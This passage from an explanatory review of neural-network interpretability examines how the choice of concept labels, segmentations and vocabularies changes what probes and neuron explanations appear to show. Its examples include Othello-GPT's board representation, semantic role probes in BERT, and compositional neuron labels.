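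Yan and colleagues also propose a way to show this uncertainty. The analyst draws many samples from the probe dataset, with repeats allowed, names the neuron for each sample, and reports a set of plausible names instead of one. Like the formula, this procedure assumes that the probe pictures are a random sample of the pictures the analyst cares about. It can show that ADE20k has too few dogs to support a conclusion about them. But resampling ADE20k never adds pictures from Pascal, so neuron 257 could be named "tent" in every sample and still respond strongly to buses.

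## Relabelling the same data: semantic roles and Othello boards

A researcher can isolate the effect of the concept vocabulary by keeping the model and inputs fixed and changing only the labels. This works when experts have already described the same data in several ways, as with semantic roles, or when a program can convert one description into another, as with the board game Othello.

### Three ways to label who did what

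Semantic roles record who did what to whom. John is the giver in both "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John", although he is the grammatical subject of only the first. Linguists disagree about how many roles there are and how to divide them up. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, compared three schemes:

- **PropBank** numbers the roles. "Arg0" is roughly the doer and "Arg1" roughly the thing acted on, whatever the verb.
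- **VerbNet** has about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Instrument, whose definitions hold for all verbs. It also groups verbs into classes by their grammatical behaviour, so "earn", "fetch" and "gain" belong together.
- **FrameNet** groups verbs by the situation they describe and gives each situation its own roles. Buying, for instance, has a Buyer, a Seller and Money.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych used an existing mapping between the schemes to get about 11,300 English sentences with all three sets of labels. They ran these sentences through multilingual BERT and trained a linear probe for each scheme. Each probe received the activations for a verb and one of the words attached to it, and predicted that word's role.

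The probes also showed which layers were useful. Instead of choosing one layer, each probe learned a weighted average of all of them. If *e*<sub>i,l</sub> is the list of activations for word *i* at layer *l*, the probe used

$$\bar{e}_i=\gamma\sum_{l} s_l\,e_{i,l},\qquad s_l=\frac{\exp(a_l)}{\sum_m \exp(a_m)}.$$

Training adjusts the numbers *a*<sub>l</sub> and the overall scale γ along with the rest of the probe. The weights *s*<sub>l</sub> are positive and add up to 1, so a weight of 0.6 on layer 3 means the probe draws mostly on that layer. Kuznetsov and Gurevych learned separate weights for the verb and for the other word. They compared these weights with those of probes for simpler tasks, such as identifying a word or its grammatical relation to another word.

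| Scheme | English roles | English accuracy | Layers most used for the English verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 0.96 | Those that hold grammatical relations |
| VerbNet | 23 | 0.94 | Those that identify the word, and some deeper ones |
| FrameNet | 189 | 0.92 | Those that identify the word |

The accuracies are close even though choosing among 189 roles is harder than choosing among five, but the layers differ. A researcher with only PropBank labels would conclude that BERT represents a verb's roles in the same layers as grammar, as earlier work with PropBank had reported, whereas one with only FrameNet labels would conclude that the roles share layers with information about individual words.

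Each conclusion fits the labels used to reach it. "Buyer" applies only to certain verbs, so a probe must identify the verb before choosing that label. "Arg0" applies to the doer of almost any verb, whom the sentence's grammar usually reveals. For the other word in each pair, all three probes mostly used the layers that hold grammatical relations.

The German version of PropBank began as a collection of FrameNet-style labels, which researchers converted semi-automatically into PropBank's numbers. The numbers are therefore consistent only among verbs that share a frame. Unlike the English PropBank probe, the German one weighted the verb's layers much as the VerbNet and FrameNet probes did. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the German result to the conversion.

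Other explanations are possible. The German collection had only 5,500 verb-role pairs, against 23,900 in English, and its PropBank labels covered ten roles instead of five. Accuracy was also much lower, at 0.71 for PropBank and 0.59 for FrameNet. More generally, neighbouring layers of BERT carry similar information, so a probe may give more weight to one layer when another would have worked nearly as well. The weights show the layers from which the labels are easiest to predict, but BERT may do the relevant computation in other layers.

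### Othello boards in black and white

The choice of labels changed where information seemed to be in the role study and what kind of representation a model seemed to have in the Othello work.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour, so the disc on a square can change colour many times.

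Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and computes 512 activations per move at each layer. It predicts a legal next move from a list of squares, such as "D3, E3", without being given the board or the rules.

After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

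Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to predict from Othello-GPT's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, only modestly better than the 27 to 29% for a network with random weights. Adding one nonlinear layer to the probes reduced the error to as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board *nonlinearly*.

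They also tested whether the model used this information. They altered its activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions mostly changed to fit that board. The activations therefore contained a description of the board that affected the model's output, but it was still unclear what form that description took.

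### The same boards as mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model and changed the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. When black is about to move, black discs are "mine", and after that move they become "yours".

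Linear probes for black, white and empty were right at most 75.0% of the time. With the new labels, they reached 99.6%, slightly better than the 98.7% that nonlinear probes achieved with the old ones. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same gap in a model they trained themselves, where linear probes reached about 75% with the old labels and 99.5% with the new.

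A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let *o* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then *c* = *o* × *t*:

| Disc | Player to move | *o* | *t* | Colour *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Yours | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
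| Mine | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose a linear function *αo* + *βt* + *γ* were positive for black and negative for white. The two black rows require *α* + *β* + *γ* > 0 and −*α* − *β* + *γ* > 0, and adding them gives *γ* > 0. The two white rows require −*α* + *β* + *γ* < 0 and *α* − *β* + *γ* < 0, and adding them gives *γ* < 0. Since *γ* can't be both positive and negative, no linear function of ownership and turn can tell the colours apart.

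A nonlinear probe can easily compute the product. A common building block of neural networks, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With two of these units,

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(o+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-o-t)-1.$$

If the activations contain directions for ownership and for whose turn it is, the nonlinear probe can compute colour from them, so it could succeed even if the model never computes colour.

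The same algebra shows that the linear probes' failure depended on which positions were sampled. If Li and colleagues had tested only positions with black to move, *t* would always have been +1 and colour would have been the same as ownership. The linear probes would have succeeded, and Li and colleagues might have reported a linear representation of black and white.

Nanda and colleagues then steered the model by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to its activations at every layer. Measured against a board with one disc flipped, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors with unchanged activations, 0.10 with this method and 0.12 with the earlier nonlinear method. For a board with one disc erased, the averages were 2.73, 0.02 and 0.11 respectively.

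The two methods steered the model about equally well when flipping discs because both make the same change to the board. In any single position, changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner. The steering results therefore show that the model uses the board, but not which labels describe it better. The simplicity of the linear method is better evidence for ownership labels, because one "mine" direction per square works on both players' turns, whereas a "black" direction would have to reverse after every move.

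*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied a chess model with the same architecture, trained on 16 million human games. The model's board can also be read with a linear probe. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features without concept labels and describe each activation with a few of them. One feature detected a knight on f3 that belonged to the player about to move. This is a single example, but the autoencoder learned the feature without being given "player to move" as a label.

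### How much a probe adds to the moves

The black-and-white probe was still right about three-quarters of the time, but some of that accuracy comes from information already in the input. For example, a square can never be empty again after someone has played on it, so the list of moves alone shows which squares are occupied.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes measuring every probe against two reference points. The *floor* is how well one can predict the target from a simple description of the input, without the model. The *ceiling* is how well one can predict it from everything in the input. The gap between them is the *headroom*.

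For a numerical target, the usual measure is *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the target's variation that the predictions account for. Call the target *T*, the simple description *O* and the full input *I*. The floor and ceiling are

$$\rho_O^2=1-\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad \rho_I^2=1-\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The top of each fraction is the average variation that remains in the target once *O* or *I* is known. If a probe on the model's activations scores *R*<sub>H</sub><sup>2</sup>, the share of the headroom that it recovers is

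$$U_H=\frac{R_H^2-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}.$$

A value of 0 means the probe does as well as the simple description, 1 means it reaches the ceiling, and a negative value means it does worse than the simple description. For categorical targets, such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead of *R*<sup>2</sup>.

The headroom shrinks when the simple description already settles most of the target, which raises the floor, or when the input reveals less about the target, which lowers the ceiling. Garg demonstrated the second case with small models trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. When the studies became noisier, the ceiling on a probe's *R*<sup>2</sup> for the total precision of the evidence fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's actual *R*<sup>2</sup> fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share of headroom recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82. The model was still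 extracting about the same share of the available information, although the drop in *R*<sup>2</sup> alone would have suggested that its representation had deteriorated.

For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg built three increasingly detailed descriptions of the moves and trained decoders on each. The most detailed records who first placed a disc on each square and how long ago, which is equivalent to a board where discs never flip. Linear probes on the activations had an accuracy of 0.745 for black, white and empty, and 0.986 for mine, yours and empty. A nonlinear probe for black, white and empty had an accuracy of 0.892.

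| Description of the moves | Floor, black/white | Headroom recovered, linear | Headroom recovered, nonlinear | Floor, mine/yours | Headroom recovered, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Also recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black-and-white probe seems to show something about the model when compared with the simplest description, but it scores below the floor set by the most detailed one. The conclusion therefore also depends on which floor the analyst chooses, and Garg recommends reporting several.

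About 46% of the squares are empty, so identifying those and guessing the colour of every other square at random would give about 73% accuracy. The linear black-and-white probe did hardly better than that.

The floors in the table came from decoders that could be nonlinear, which might seem unfair to a linear probe. Garg therefore repeated the comparison using only linear decoders, adding the model's activations to the most detailed description of the moves. For black and white labels, accuracy went from 0.768 to 0.767, so the activations added nothing that a linear decoder could use. Accuracy for mine and yours labels rose from 0.808 to 0.989, because the activations supplied nearly all the information about flips that the description lacked.

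The baseline also depends on a choice of vocabulary. Garg's description records whether each disc was placed by the player about to move or by the opponent, which suits the mine/yours labels. Using only this description, a linear decoder got 76% of squares right with black/white labels and 80% with mine/yours labels. The nonlinear decoder narrowed the gap to about one percentage point, as expected if working out colour required an extra multiplication.

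### Places, true statements and users

Garg applied the same method to three well-known studies of large language models. The simple descriptions were counts of words or short letter strings in the text. The true ceilings are unknown because predicting where a city is requires knowledge from outside the text. Garg set them to 1, which can only lower a positive score. But a better decoder might raise the floor, so the shares are approximate.

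In the first study, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, to predict the coordinates of named places and the dates of people, works and news headlines. The table gives results for the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

| Target | Floor from spelling (*R*<sup>2</sup>) | Probe, 7B and 70B (*R*<sup>2</sup>) | Headroom recovered, 7B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
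| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.70, 0.77 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 | 0.63, 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −0.17, 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.46, 0.58 |
| Entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79, 0.89 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56, 0.75 | 0.21, 0.54 |

A name's spelling alone predicts a surprising amount about location. The probes predict location much better than spelling does for the world and the United States, but not for New York City, where names often include a borough or a number. There, the larger model's score is within the margin of error of the spelling-only baseline. Whether Llama-2 seems to represent location therefore depends on how finely the analyst defines it.

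In the second study, Marks and Tegmark found directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. In most of their datasets, wording alone predicted truth little better than chance. The exceptions were two datasets about which of two numbers is larger, where wording alone scored 0.97 and 0.99, so a high score on them reveals little about the model.

Training on one dataset and testing on another is more informative, because patterns in wording often don't carry over to the second dataset. After training on the two number datasets, Garg's text decoder scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, about the same as guessing, while the published probes scored 0.97. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the decoder scored 0.50 on negated translations, and the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

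Transfer failed in other cases. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" ones, the probes were right 7% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Predictions based on wording alone were all wrong, because the cues that indicated truth in the first dataset indicated falsehood in the second. Garg does not calculate headroom in such cases, since a floor far below chance is not a sensible baseline.

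In the third study, Chen and colleagues used probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a chat version of Llama-2. Their best probes had accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. Garg's text decoder, which did not use the model, reached 0.92 to 0.98, and the best probes were all within its margin of error. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used for steering, scored below the text decoder on all four attributes.

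This result reflects the examples more than the model. Two language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was easy to find in the text. When Garg trained the text decoder on one model's conversations and tested it on the other's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the cues came from the writing style of a particular model. The published accuracies don't establish whether the chat model represents its users. A better test would use conversations in which the attribute isn't easy to find in the text.

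### Whether "mine" and "yours" belong to the model

Probes of Othello models clearly work better with mine/yours labels than with black/white ones. The model may compute in these terms, or they may just be a better human guess. Researchers have since made them the default. For instance, the 2025 study *How GPT learns layer by layer* trains its Othello-GPT probes on "own", "enemy" and "empty".

Some evidence for these labels doesn't depend on probe accuracy. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT models, contain *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier positions in a sequence. Nanda and colleagues found heads in Othello-GPT that draw only on moves by the player about to move, and others that draw only on the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues found many such heads in their own model. They also point out that a legal move depends only on which discs are yours and which are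 your opponent's. By tracking ownership rather than colour, a model can apply one rule on every turn instead of a separate rule for each player.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the model also stores the board in some other linear form. They trained a probe at layer 5 to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, and it was right 99.4% of the time. Then they removed the directions the probe used to distinguish the three states, and trained a new probe on the remaining activations. The new probe was right 33% of the time, no better than chance. If the layer held a second linear copy of ownership, the new probe would have been much more accurate.

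They also tried to describe individual neurons with short rules, such as "this square is empty, the next is theirs and the one after is mine". The rules could also mention the latest move and any flipped discs. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the rules explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Switching off neurons whose rules described a particular pattern made the model less likely to predict moves that were legal because of that pattern.

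More than half the neurons in the layer did not fit such rules. They may follow longer rules, work in groups, or respond to something nobody has yet proposed a label for. Fitting rules of the same length using black and white as labels would be a useful comparison. If those rules fitted as many neurons, the count of 913 would be weak evidence about which vocabulary the model uses.

Even a correct description of the board may not explain a particular prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that it may use shortcuts when few squares are empty. Changing the board representation still changed its late-game predictions, so it probably uses both the board and shortcuts.

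Hazineh and colleagues could read the board from a one-layer model's activations with a linear probe, but altering that information did not affect the moves the model predicted. The labels described something in the activations that the model did not appear to use.

Other vocabularies also fit. Nanda and colleagues found a linear direction for whether the latest move had flipped a disc, and subtracting it changed the model's predictions in the expected way. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) labelled moves instead of squares. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could separate three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc and playing out of turn. These labels aren't an alternative to "mine" and "yours", as "black" and "white" were, because a model could compute ownership first and legality afterwards.

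Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, raise a harder problem by dividing up the same information differently. An ordinary linear probe has 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of 64 squares. It treats "D3 is mine" and "D4 is mine" as unrelated facts. Lee and colleagues instead learned a short vector **r**<sub>s</sub> for each square and another, **f**<sub>c</sub>, for each state. A linear map turns the model's activations into a table of numbers **B**, and the score for square *s* being in state *c* is

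$$\ell_{s,c}=\mathbf{r}_s^{\top}\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{f}_c.$$

In this version, "mine" is a single concept that combines with any square. The probe matched the ordinary probe's 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Using a standard method to compress the ordinary probe to a similar size reduced its accuracy to 85%. About 60% of the nearest neighbours among the learned square vectors were also neighbours on the board, far more than in the control experiments. Steering with either probe left almost no errors.

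The evidence therefore supports at least two ontologies, one in which the board is 192 separate facts and another in which it is squares combined with owners. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself uses the second, and they note that an analyst has to know what structure to look for before training such a probe.

Nanda and colleagues make a similar point with an example from physics. Suppose a model that calculates gravity has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. An analyst would call this representation nonlinear if the data were labelled with distance, but linear if they were labelled with squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. The rules of Othello likewise give a reason to prefer ownership to colour, but few concepts that researchers look for in language models have such clear rules.

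## Segments, parts and the length of the concept list

An Othello board comes divided into 64 squares, so the researchers who relabelled it only had to choose what to call the contents. Photographs have no such squares. Before anyone can attach a word to part of a picture, a person or a program has to decide where that part begins and ends. Concept methods mostly get their regions in one of three ways:

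- **Hand-drawn masks.** People outline each thing and name it, as in Broden. The work is slow, which limits both the number of pictures and the number of words.
- **Superpixels.** A program such as SLIC groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into roughly as many patches as the analyst requests. The patches have no names and may cut across objects.
- **Trained segmenters.** These are neural networks that outline things. Some find only a fixed set of categories. Segment Anything (SAM), from Meta, outlines wholes and parts without naming them, while open-vocabulary segmenters match regions to any words that the user types in.

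### How ACE turns segments into concepts

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, used superpixels to find concepts for TCAV without labelled examples. Their method, ACE, explains one class of a trained classifier at a time:

1. The analyst takes 50 pictures of the class and cuts each one three times with SLIC, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. That makes 145 segments per picture and 7,250 in total.
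2. ACE resizes each segment to the network's input size, pads it with grey, and records its activations at a late layer.
3. A clustering algorithm, *k*-means, sorts the segments into 25 groups with similar activations. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group.
4. ACE discards rare groups. A group survives if its segments come from more than half of the pictures, or if it has more than 100 segments. It also survives with more than 50 segments from over a quarter of the pictures.
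5. Each surviving group serves as the positive examples for a concept activation vector, and TCAV scores its influence on the class.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 of the 1,000 classes that Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier, can recognise. For police vans, the important concepts included tyres and the police logo, while asphalt was unimportant. For basketball, players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. This finding is plausible because jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected, and an analyst with a fixed list of concepts might have missed it.

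The way ACE cuts up a picture limits which concepts it can find. In the finest cut, segments average about 1.25% of the picture, so a bird's eye will usually fall in the same segment as feathers. In the coarsest cut, they average about 7%, so a van that fills half the picture will be split across roughly seven segments, and ACE can find its wheels or windows but not the whole van. Resizing the segments also removes information about size. ACE grouped two car windows together although one was twice as big, which is sensible for windows but would hide a network's reliance on size. Relations between separate regions, such as a rider being above a horse, cannot become concepts.

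The number of groups also matters. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether they should count as one concept, "ocean". Another clustering algorithm they tried typically produced 30 to 70 groups instead of 25. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, defaults to 10 groups and lets the user change the number. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since their features split as the dictionary grows.

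People still have to name the groups. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe sets of segments with one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one set, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head", so they disagreed about granularity even though they had seen the same segments.

Ghorbani and colleagues also checked that the concepts matter to the network. When they removed the five most important ones, the network misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had previously got right. This shows that the removed regions mattered, but a different segmentation could have covered many of the same pixels and divided them into different concepts.

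### Changing the segmenter

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, compared segmenters on the same trained classifiers. They used LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by hiding parts of the picture. Let *z*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if segment *i* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let *f*(*z*) be the classifier's score for the altered picture. LIME samples many such pictures and finds the weights *w* that minimise

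$$\sum_z e^{-h(z)/\sigma^2}\Big(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2.$$

Here *h*(*z*) is the number of hidden segments, and σ controls how quickly a picture's influence falls as more of its segments are hidden. A segment with a large positive weight *w*<sub>i</sub> supports the prediction.

One of their pictures shows a dog playing a guitar, which the classifier labelled "acoustic guitar" with probability 0.31 and "golden retriever" with 0.24. Suppose the guitar score is exactly proportional to how much of the guitar is visible. If one segment follows the guitar's outline, it gets all the weight. But if one superpixel contains 60% of the guitar and the dog's chest, and another contains the rest of the guitar and some wall, they get 60% and 40% of the weight. The explanation then also highlights the chest and the wall, although neither affects the score.

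Knab and colleagues compared SAM with four conventional algorithms, including SLIC. They report that SAM produced better explanations on several standard measures and that its segments more closely matched things people recognise. They caution that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the classifier works.

An experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues gives some reason for that caution. They pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, Inception-V3 recognised more than 80% of the resulting images. If a network can recognise a zebra from patches of skin alone, patches may describe the network better than the zebra's outline does, even if people prefer the outline.

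An analyst using SAM also has to choose how finely to divide the image. Knab and colleagues arrange SAM's segments in a tree, with a car above its doors and windscreen, and drop any segment smaller than 500 pixels. LIME first scores the wholes. If the analyst wants more detail, it then divides only the highest-scoring wholes into parts and scores those. This limits the number of segments, which matters because 10 segments can be visible or hidden in 1,024 combinations and 80 segments in more than 10<sup>24</sup>. But if one part of an object raises the score and another lowers it by the same amount, the whole will look unimportant and the analyst may never see either part.

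### Combining words

Even with the regions fixed, the conclusion depends on how the vocabulary can describe them. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels of a probe dataset: 850 on car wheels, 50 on bicycle wheels and 100 on car bodies. Cars cover 10,000 pixels in total and bicycles 4,000. Wheels make up 3,000 of these, half on cars and half on bicycles. The table uses the overlap score from Network Dissection.

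| Vocabulary | Label | Shared pixels | Pixels in either region | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | bicycle | 50 | 4,950 | 0.01 |
| Objects | **car** | 950 | 10,050 | 0.09 |
| Objects and parts | **wheel** | 900 | 3,100 | 0.29 |
| Combinations as well | **wheel AND car** | 850 | 1,650 | 0.52 |
| Combinations as well | **wheel AND NOT bicycle** | 850 | 1,650 | 0.52 |

When the concept list contains only object names, the neuron is labelled a car detector. Adding parts changes the label to wheel detector, and allowing combinations produces a tie between two labels. These cover the same pixels because every wheel in this dataset belongs to a car or a bicycle. They imply different responses to the wheels of a pram, but the dataset has no pram wheels to test this.

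Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, introduced labels of this kind, built with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts from single concepts, adds one concept at a time and keeps the ten best formulas at each step. They applied it to 512 neurons in a ResNet18 scene classifier, with 1,105 concepts from ADE20k. One neuron was labelled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Neuron 106 had the single-word label "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. When the search allowed up to three concepts, the label was "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court", with an overlap of 0.12. With up to ten, the label also included tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, and the overlap rose to 0.17. The neuron apparently responds to most kinds of sports field, and "bullring" was just the best single-word label.

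Longer labels also made the neurons look more specialised. When each label was limited to one concept, 15 neurons shared the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels in use belonged to a single neuron. That share rose to 97% when labels could contain up to three concepts. An analyst counting distinct detectors would get very different totals for the same network depending on the label length allowed.

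The average overlap rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was expected regardless of what the neurons do, because a higher limit still allows every shorter formula. Changing the pictures gave better evidence. A neuron for non-blue water contributed strongly to the prediction "swimming hole", and when Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, several networks changed their prediction to "grotto". This effect could be predicted from the "NOT blue" part of the neuron's description, but not from "water" alone.

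Combinations of labels can partly make up for a missing one. Mu and Andreas interpret "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. They inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. These judgements depend on somebody spotting what the listed objects have in common, so a person who did not think of rails would have counted that neuron among the 31%.

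Whether interpretable neurons seem good or bad for accuracy also depends partly on the vocabulary. In the scene classifier, neurons with higher overlap tended to be active on pictures that the network classified correctly (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas then studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They described its neurons by common words, parts of speech and the number of words the two sentences share, and the correlation was −0.60. This simple vocabulary can fully describe only neurons that follow shortcuts. One such neuron responded to "nobody" in the second sentence, and adding "Nobody but" to "the ladies are cooking" made the model wrongly predict a contradiction.

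### When the search misses the best formula

With Broden's 1,198 concepts and three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are about 15 billion ways to build a formula of up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas's search examines only a small fraction of them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that always finds the formula with the highest overlap. It calculates upper and lower limits on the overlap each partial formula could reach, and drops any whose upper limit is below what another is guaranteed to reach.

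The usual search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. Where the two searches disagreed in the ResNet, their average overlaps were close, at 0.073 for the usual search and 0.077 for the optimal one. But the formulas could still differ in meaning. One neuron's best formula changed from "(table OR sink) AND white" to "(white AND table) OR sink", so sinks no longer had to be white.

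Some disagreements were exact ties, like the wheel example. The usual search labelled one neuron "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, although the dataset has no pictures of them. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score without that exception.

### Masks for any word

Both searches need a mask for every concept. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin replaced hand-drawn masks with CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary segmenter, so an analyst can type in any list of words.

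To find out how much the masks matter, they labelled the same 512 neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with human masks and once with CAT-Seg's, using ADE20k's pictures and words both times. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found a separate formula for each. The two sets of labels shared between 82% and 91% of their concepts in the three lowest ranges, 70% in the fourth, and only 56% in the highest, which analysts most often use to name a neuron. The average overlap scores in the highest range were similar, at 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with CAT-Seg's, so they did not show how many labels had changed.

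Some changes were minor, such as "CD player" becoming "video player", and others were segmentation errors, such as vertical tanks labelled as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin tried to merge related concepts using WordNet, a database that organises words from general to specific, but could unify only 4% of the concepts. Another 8% had replaced concepts that they appeared with in over three-quarters of the relevant pictures, such as "mountain" and "hill". But 19% had replaced concepts that they rarely or never appeared with, so different names for the same thing cannot explain all the disagreement.

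The consequences were more serious for a bird classifier, which La Rosa and Gilpin explained in three ways. Using ADE20k's pictures and human masks, they found neurons that matched "pool table" with an overlap of 0.328 and "car" with 0.22. Both scores are far above Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04, but neither concept is relevant to identifying birds. A segmenter limited to everyday categories mostly returned "bird" or "animal" for the strongest activations. CAT-Seg, with a list that included species, colours and parts, returned more specific labels.

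La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the labelled concepts were visible in the pictures and whether they were relevant to telling birds apart. The everyday categories scored highest on visibility, at 3.83 against 3.32 for CAT-Seg. On relevance, CAT-Seg scored 4.30, the everyday categories 2.59 and the ADE20k labels 1.51. The label "bird" is accurate for every picture but explains little about how the network distinguishes species. CAT-Seg's advantage on relevance is partly due to La Rosa and Gilpin having refined its list for this task.

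They recommend such refinement in general. One neuron in the scene classifier had the label "trade name", with an overlap of 0.093, but seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which ADE20k does not label. When they added those words, the new formula scored higher. The search uses an added word only if it improves the overlap, which keeps out words that don't fit. It also means that the score cannot fall as an analyst adds words, so a higher score is weak evidence that the list is complete.

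### How many concepts people can use

Longer lists and formulas describe more of what a network does, but people have to read them. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example that uses 37 weighted concepts to explain why a picture was classified as a bedroom. They tested the effect of length on 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

Each participant in the concept groups saw a picture and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the ones it contained. An interface used the ticks to compute scores for four possible scenes, and the participant was asked to choose the scene that the network had predicted. A fourth group saw only example pictures for each scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues had selected pictures for which ticking the concepts correctly would give the network's answer the highest score.

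| Explanation | Participants | Present concepts ticked | Median time per picture | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participant's ticks gave the network's answer the highest score. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People spent longer on longer lists, but their time per concept fell from about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts to 1.4 with 32.

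The groups were small, and the share of concepts ticked varied widely, with standard deviations of 25 to 29 percentage points. If those figures describe differences between participants, the drop in that share between 8 and 32 concepts is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The drop between 16 and 32 concepts could easily be due to chance, as could the small advantage of concept lists over example pictures.

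Missing more concepts did not make people noticeably worse at predicting the network's answer. Longer lists may contain enough redundant evidence to compensate. The extra concepts still took time to review, with no measurable benefit in this study.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network's predictions, and asked which they preferred. Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts received 82% of the choices, and 16 was the most popular at 33%. Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts in an explanation, though they note that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list.

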